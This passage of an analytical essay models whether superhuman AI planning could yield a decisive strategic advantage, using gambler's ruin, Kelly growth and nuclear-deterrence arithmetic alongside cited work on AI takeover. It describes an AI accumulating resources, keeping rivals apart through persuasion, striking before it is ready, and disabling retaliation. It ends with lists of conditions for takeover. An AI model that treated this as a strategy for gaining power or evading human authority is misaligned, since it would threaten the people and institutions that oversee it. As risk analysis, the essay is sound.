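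It would also be hard to recognise a better strategist. Suppose one chief executive's major decisions turn out well 60% of the time and another's 50%. Telling the two apart with 5% error rates would take about 270 comparable decisions, by the calculation for biased coins, and most executives make fewer than that in a career. A company could therefore have a much better planner in charge without being able to prove it from the results, and an AI trained on those results would learn just as slowly. An AI company that ran thousands of similar businesses at once would have far more decisions to learn from than any human executive has had.

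## When a planning edge becomes a decisive advantage

A planning edge too small to notice in any single decision can still determine who wins a long contest. Its effect depends on how often the two sides meet, how much they stake each time, and what the winner can do with its gains. A ceiling on planning ability limits the size of the edge but not these other factors.

### Winning everything with a 51% edge

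The simplest model of such a contest is *gambler's ruin*. Two players bet one unit at a time until one of them has all the units. If a player starts with i of the N units and wins each bet with probability p, its chance of ending with everything is

(1 − rⁱ) / (1 − rᴺ), where r = (1 − p)/p

or simply i/N if p is exactly one half.

Suppose an AI holds 10 units and its rivals hold the other 190. With no edge, it ends up with everything 5% of the time. If it wins 51% of its bets against them, that rises to about 33%. When it fails, it usually fails early, while a short losing streak can still wipe it out. Once it has 50 units, its chance of winning everything is about 86%.

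The size of the bets matters as much as the edge. If the AI has to stake all 10 units at a time, its chance of winning falls to 7%, because luck decides a short contest. If it can bet a tenth of a unit at a time, its chance rises to 98%. A better planner with few resources should therefore look for many small contests, and its richer rivals should try to force a few large ones.

Small contests take time, however. When the AI wins everything through one-unit bets, it needs about 7,500 of them on average. At one bet a day, that takes about 20 years, which gives its rivals plenty of time to notice.

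### Kelly's limit on growth

A player whose capital has grown would normally raise its bets too. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast capital can grow in that case. His gambler has a private wire that reports the results of baseball games while bookmakers still offer even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler bets everything and doubles the money on every game. If it is right only 55% of the time, betting everything still gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler has only about a 0.25% chance of having any money left after ten games.

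Kelly's solution is to stake a fixed share of the capital, which for a wire of accuracy a is 2a − 1. In the long run the capital then grows by

G = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits per round, where one bit is a doubling. G is also the mutual information between the wire's message and the result of the game.

| Accuracy | Share staked | Growth per round | Rounds to double | Typical growth over 1,000 rounds |
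|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0003 bits | 3,500 | 1.2-fold |
| 55% | 10% | 0.007 bits | 138 | 150-fold |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 bits | 34 | 560 million-fold |

For small edges, growth rises with the square of the edge, so a planner whose accuracy improves from 51% to 55% grows its capital 25 times as fast. The planner also has to choose its stakes well. At 55% accuracy, a gambler who stakes 20% of the capital each time instead of 10% gets no long-run growth.

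Kelly's result holds for fair odds. *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998) reports a more general result by Barron and Cover. In any market whose periods are independent, extra information raises an investor's growth rate by at most its mutual information with the market's outcome. This ceiling applies to every investor, however intelligent. If the available news contains 0.007 bits about each outcome, nobody can use it to grow their money faster than the 55% gambler. But an investor who uses all of that information still pulls far ahead of one who uses none.

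### Why most edges do not compound

A small edge compounds into a large advantage only over many rounds. After ten rounds at 55% accuracy, the gambler's typical gain is 5%, with about an even chance of being behind. After 100 rounds, the typical gain is 65% and the chance of being behind is 31%. After 1,000 rounds, that chance falls to about 6%. A government that fights one major war in a generation gets hardly any benefit from an edge of this size.

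An edge can also shrink as rivals learn. The gambler's accuracy is valuable only because the bookmakers don't have the same information. If they catch up enough to halve the edge every 100 rounds, the gambler's money will typically grow less than twofold, however long the betting continues. AI Impacts suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive" because people look for patterns and respond to the ones they find. In an even contest, a player has no edge to compound against an opponent who uses an equilibrium strategy.

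Large bets move prices. Suppose other people have bet $1,000 on each of two teams, and the winners share the whole pool. A gambler who picks the right team 55% of the time does best by betting about $106, which gains about $5 on average. A bet of more than about $220 lowers the payout so much that it loses money on average. A gambler with a million dollars can therefore gain no more per round than one with a few hundred, and growth that began exponentially becomes linear. Fees can remove the edge. If the track keeps 10% of the pool, a winning dollar at even odds returns $1.80, so a dollar bet returns an average of 99 cents and the gambler should stop betting.

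Some winnings can't be reinvested. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. At 55% accuracy and even odds, he gains $1,000 on average over 10,000 weeks. With reinvestment, a single dollar would typically grow to more than 10²¹ dollars over the same number of rounds, assuming someone would accept the bets. Politics often resembles the restricted version, because a party that wins by a landslide can't save its surplus votes for the next election.

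Finally, weaker rivals may combine. In gambler's ruin this makes no difference, because the AI has to win the same 190 units whether it faces one opponent or nineteen. It can matter when a side's strength depends on its resources. Suppose that a side's chance of winning a fight is proportional to its resources multiplied by its skill, and that the winner takes everything the loser had. An AI with 10 units and twice its rivals' skill beats a single rival of equal size two times in three. It has about a 20% chance of beating all nineteen if it fights them in turn, but only 9.5% if they fight it together. With equal skill, its chance is 5% either way. In this example, then, an alliance roughly halves the AI's chance of winning if it is the better planner, and makes no difference if it is only average. An AI with an edge would therefore have a reason to keep its rivals apart, and skill at persuasion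 might help it do so.

### Thin margins and tiny leads

The argument from computational complexity, as Gwern set it out, has three premises about hard problems followed by two about rewards. The two about rewards are that solving slightly larger problems earns only slightly more, and that slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences. *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes both.

Gwern points out that competition magnifies small differences. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and take the whole prize. If a shipping company keeps 3% of its revenue as profit and better planning cuts its costs by 1.5%, its profit rises by almost half. This works only while there are costs left to cut. If all the company's costs depend on distance and its routes are already within 0.05% of the shortest possible, perfect planning would raise its profit by less than 2%.

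Gwern responds to the second by arguing that advantages accumulate. If success requires several things at once, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity, their effects multiply. Improving each of 20 such factors by 10% raises the result almost sevenfold. He also gives an example from chess, where Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882 and Komodo, a leading program in 2016, was rated 3358. The gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in one game, from which he calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. He treats the expected score as a chance of winning, which ignores draws. Correcting this needn't weaken the example, because Komodo would have the same score and never lose a match if it won 88% of its games and drew the rest.

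The extreme case is Hutter's society of near-optimal agents, where a tiny lead might decide who survives. Its members compete for computing resources, so those that seek resources spread and the others die out. The gambler's ruin problem shows that such a small edge needs many bets to be decisive. If two players start with 100 units each and bet one unit at a time, a player who wins 51% of the bets ends with everything 98% of the time. A player who wins only 50.01% has the same chance if both start with 10,000 units, but the contest then lasts about 48 million bets on average. Software agents might interact that often, but governments and large companies make far fewer important decisions.

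### AI against people who have AI

Barak and Edelman think a superintelligence should be compared with people who have powerful AI of their own, not with people as they are today, as it often is in stories of an AI takeover. People's tools will include what Barak and Edelman call short-term AI, which produces things that others can check on their merits, such as software or a bridge design. An AI that pursued its own long-range goals would have to defeat people who had these tools. Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Since both have excellent engineers, the second can be ahead only in long-range strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect AI to have little advantage.

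They give several reasons to expect the people to keep up. Developers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a long-term AI. Solutions are usually easier to check than to find, so a person or a simpler program could verify work that neither could have produced. People could also use AI to build software with mathematical proofs of security, which would make sensitive systems harder to hack.

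Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence. He argues that people do badly at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. Nobody has run such a contest between two companies, so the size of the gap is unknown.

The arithmetic of compounding somewhat strengthens Barak and Edelman's case. A strategy that takes five years to show results allows only 20 rounds in a century. Typical growth over those 20 rounds is about 10% at 55% accuracy, and only about 50% even at 60% accuracy. A long-range edge therefore compounds slowly unless the AI can pursue many strategies at once. Short-term edges compound much faster, but both companies in this comparison have them.

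However, the division between adviser and chief executive may not last. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes an AI that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. The human-led company would then plan as well as its AI-run rival, but only because an AI was running it too.

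### Planning, speed, copies and resources

Barak and Edelman cite Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence based on speed, on large numbers working together, and on quality of thought. A ceiling on planning limits only quality of thought. Resources are another source of advantage. The table changes one source of advantage at a time in the example of the AI with 10 of the 200 units.

| Change | Chance of ending with everything |
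|---|---|
| None (51% of bets won, one-unit bets) | 33% |
| Better planning: 52% of bets won | 55% |
| Twice the speed | 33%, in half the time |
| Ten copies, each betting a tenth of a unit independently | 98% |
| Ten copies that always make the same mistakes | 33% |
| Twice the resources: 20 units at the start | 55% |

For small edges, the result depends almost entirely on the AI's edge multiplied by its resources, so doubling its resources helps as much as doubling its edge. Similarly, the chess engine Leela can give up a rook and still beat people who are sufficiently weaker. Adding copies of the AI helps most, but only if they make different mistakes, and ten copies of one model may well make the same ones.

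Software also differs from people most in how easily it can be copied. Gwern notes that producing a world champion at Go takes millions of children and more than 15 years of training, while a program as good as AlphaZero can run on another computer as soon as someone copies it. He adds that if computers could run exact emulations of human brains, society would change radically even if no individual mind became more capable. Software could therefore gain a large advantage from running many copies, even if the ceiling on planning is low.

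Speed has more limited benefits. Hutter observes that if an agent speeds up and its environment doesn't, the agent has more time to think about each observation but gets less new information per thought. He expects it to make better decisions, though perhaps only up to a point. A very fast planner gains little from its speed if it has to wait five years for the results of a drug trial, but it may gain a lot when trading against other software.

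The AI also needs permission or some other way to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists relevant abilities, autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination and surrounding institutions as separate contributors to an AI's power. It doesn't combine them in a specific formula, since their importance varies from case to case. The same model has much less direct influence if it recommends payments than if it makes them, so a company can change an AI's power without changing its intelligence.

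### How long a lead lasts

A planner may need its advantage to last for years, so it matters how quickly rivals catch up. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of how AI that improves AI might grow, Ord (2026) notes that faster growth would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. A rival six months behind on the same path has 71% of the leader's ability if ability doubles every year, but less than 2% if it doubles every month.

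Each round of improvement takes some time, which Ord calls the *generation time*. His main result is that ability can reach infinity by a fixed date, as some models predict, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In an example he takes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on, and becomes infinite within four years. If no round can take less than three months, speed after four years is only 32 times its starting value, and it keeps doubling every three months.

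Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but improving its initial training takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips could take decades. He sketches an explosion that speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles into fast exponential growth and finally levels off. While speed doubled every three months, a rival six months behind would have a quarter of the leader's speed. The rival would catch up once both had levelled off at the same height, so the leader would have a limited time to turn its lead into a permanent advantage.

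The two might not plateau at the same level, though. Ord lists several possible ceilings besides the limits of intelligence itself, including the available training data, the type of hardware and the type of algorithm. A leader that moved to a better type of hardware could stay ahead of a rival that had reached the limit of the old one. He also points out that many models of an intelligence explosion are about efficiency rather than intelligence. They describe a rapidly growing workforce of AI researchers who don't necessarily get any smarter. Whoever owned that workforce could gain an enormous advantage in numbers even if planning quality had stopped improving.

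### Major and decisive advantages

An AI doesn't need to dominate the world to do great harm. Sotala calls an AI's lead a *major strategic advantage* if it is large enough to threaten the world with a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. An AI could have this without a decisive advantage if, for example, it could release a deadly virus but not control what happened afterwards.

The argument for a practical ceiling is weaker when applied to a major advantage than to a decisive one. Causing a catastrophe may need only one *crucial capability*, as Sotala calls it, such as skill in cyberwarfare or biological warfare. Causing one doesn't necessarily take superhuman intelligence, since anyone who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. The level of skill required depends on the world's defences.

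Competition between AIs could also lead one of them to act before it was ready. Suppose two AIs could each achieve a decisive advantage with enough preparation. Each risks losing to the other if it waits, so an AI that expects its chances to get worse may attack even if it will probably fail. Evidence that an AI would probably lose a struggle for control is therefore no reason to think it wouldn't start one, and a failed attempt could still kill millions of people.

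### Whether deterrence would hold

Nuclear weapons are the clearest obstacle to a decisive advantage, because they allow a country that is losing in every other way to destroy the winner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of current thinking, describes the view that the first to build powerful AI could overcome this obstacle and turn its lead into a lasting global advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls this possibility deeply uncertain, but warns that governments may become very worried about it anyway.

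Some fear that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks such plans would be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it makes a lasting difference.

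*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worth the risk. If π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost, the attacker must value victory at more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If we ignore the fixed cost, victory must be worth 99 times the damage when π is 1%, and a ninth of it when π is 90%. High values of π are hard to reach, because one surviving submarine may be enough to retaliate. If a rival has ten submarines and an AI has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it finds all ten only 60% of the time. At 99% per submarine, it finds them all 90% of the time. These last few percentage points look like saturation on a graph of submarines found, but they make a large difference to whether deterrence holds.

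The paper concludes that deterrence fails in a race to build human-level AI, but it assumes that the winner completely dominates the loser, who then can't retaliate. That assumption is the point in dispute, so the conclusion doesn't help settle it.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) finds that deterrence survives in some scenarios but not in others, and identifies timing as the main concern. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, part of the American deterrent, began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up the search for weaknesses, an attacker may find new ones faster than a defender can rebuild its fleet. An attacker that needs new sensors or interceptors also has to build them, and its rival may notice before they are ready. A cyberattack on the command system needs much less construction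 and gives less warning.

States might instead try to stop each other from gaining such a lead. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to dominance. They expect this to slow AI progress but not halt it permanently, and warn that sabotage could escalate into war. Deterrence of either kind also depends on each side judging the other's strength correctly. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. They add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

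### Conditions for a decisive advantage

Superhuman planning could become decisive through steady accumulation or through a single move. Accumulation requires all or nearly all of the following:

- The AI plans better than people who have strong short-term AI, and not just better than people alone.
- It makes a very large number of decisions, each of them small compared with what it owns, and its copies don't all make the same mistakes.
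- It can reinvest what it wins, in markets or institutions large enough to absorb the bigger stakes.
- Its gains build up faster than rivals can learn from it, copy it or steal its methods.
- Its rivals don't combine against it or cut off its access to money, computers and people while it is still weak.

A single move doesn't need compounding, but it has demanding conditions of its own:

- The AI has at least one crucial capability that can disable every rival able to retaliate, not just most of them.
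- It has the equipment and access to carry out the attack, and can get them without alerting its targets.
- It acts before defences improve enough to stop it.
- It can survive the attack and keep control afterwards. Otherwise it has a major advantage but not a decisive one.

Even a planner far better than any person would probably not gain a decisive advantage in situations like these:

- A few large decisions settle the outcome, and luck matters more than the difference in skill.
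- Rivals can find a strategy that no opponent can exploit.
- Progress depends on factories or experiments that take as long for the AI as for everyone else, and that others can observe.
- Other countries or companies have AI of similar quality before the leader has made its position permanent.
- People still control most of the resources and can withdraw the AI's authority, and enough weapons would survive any attack to make retaliation certain.
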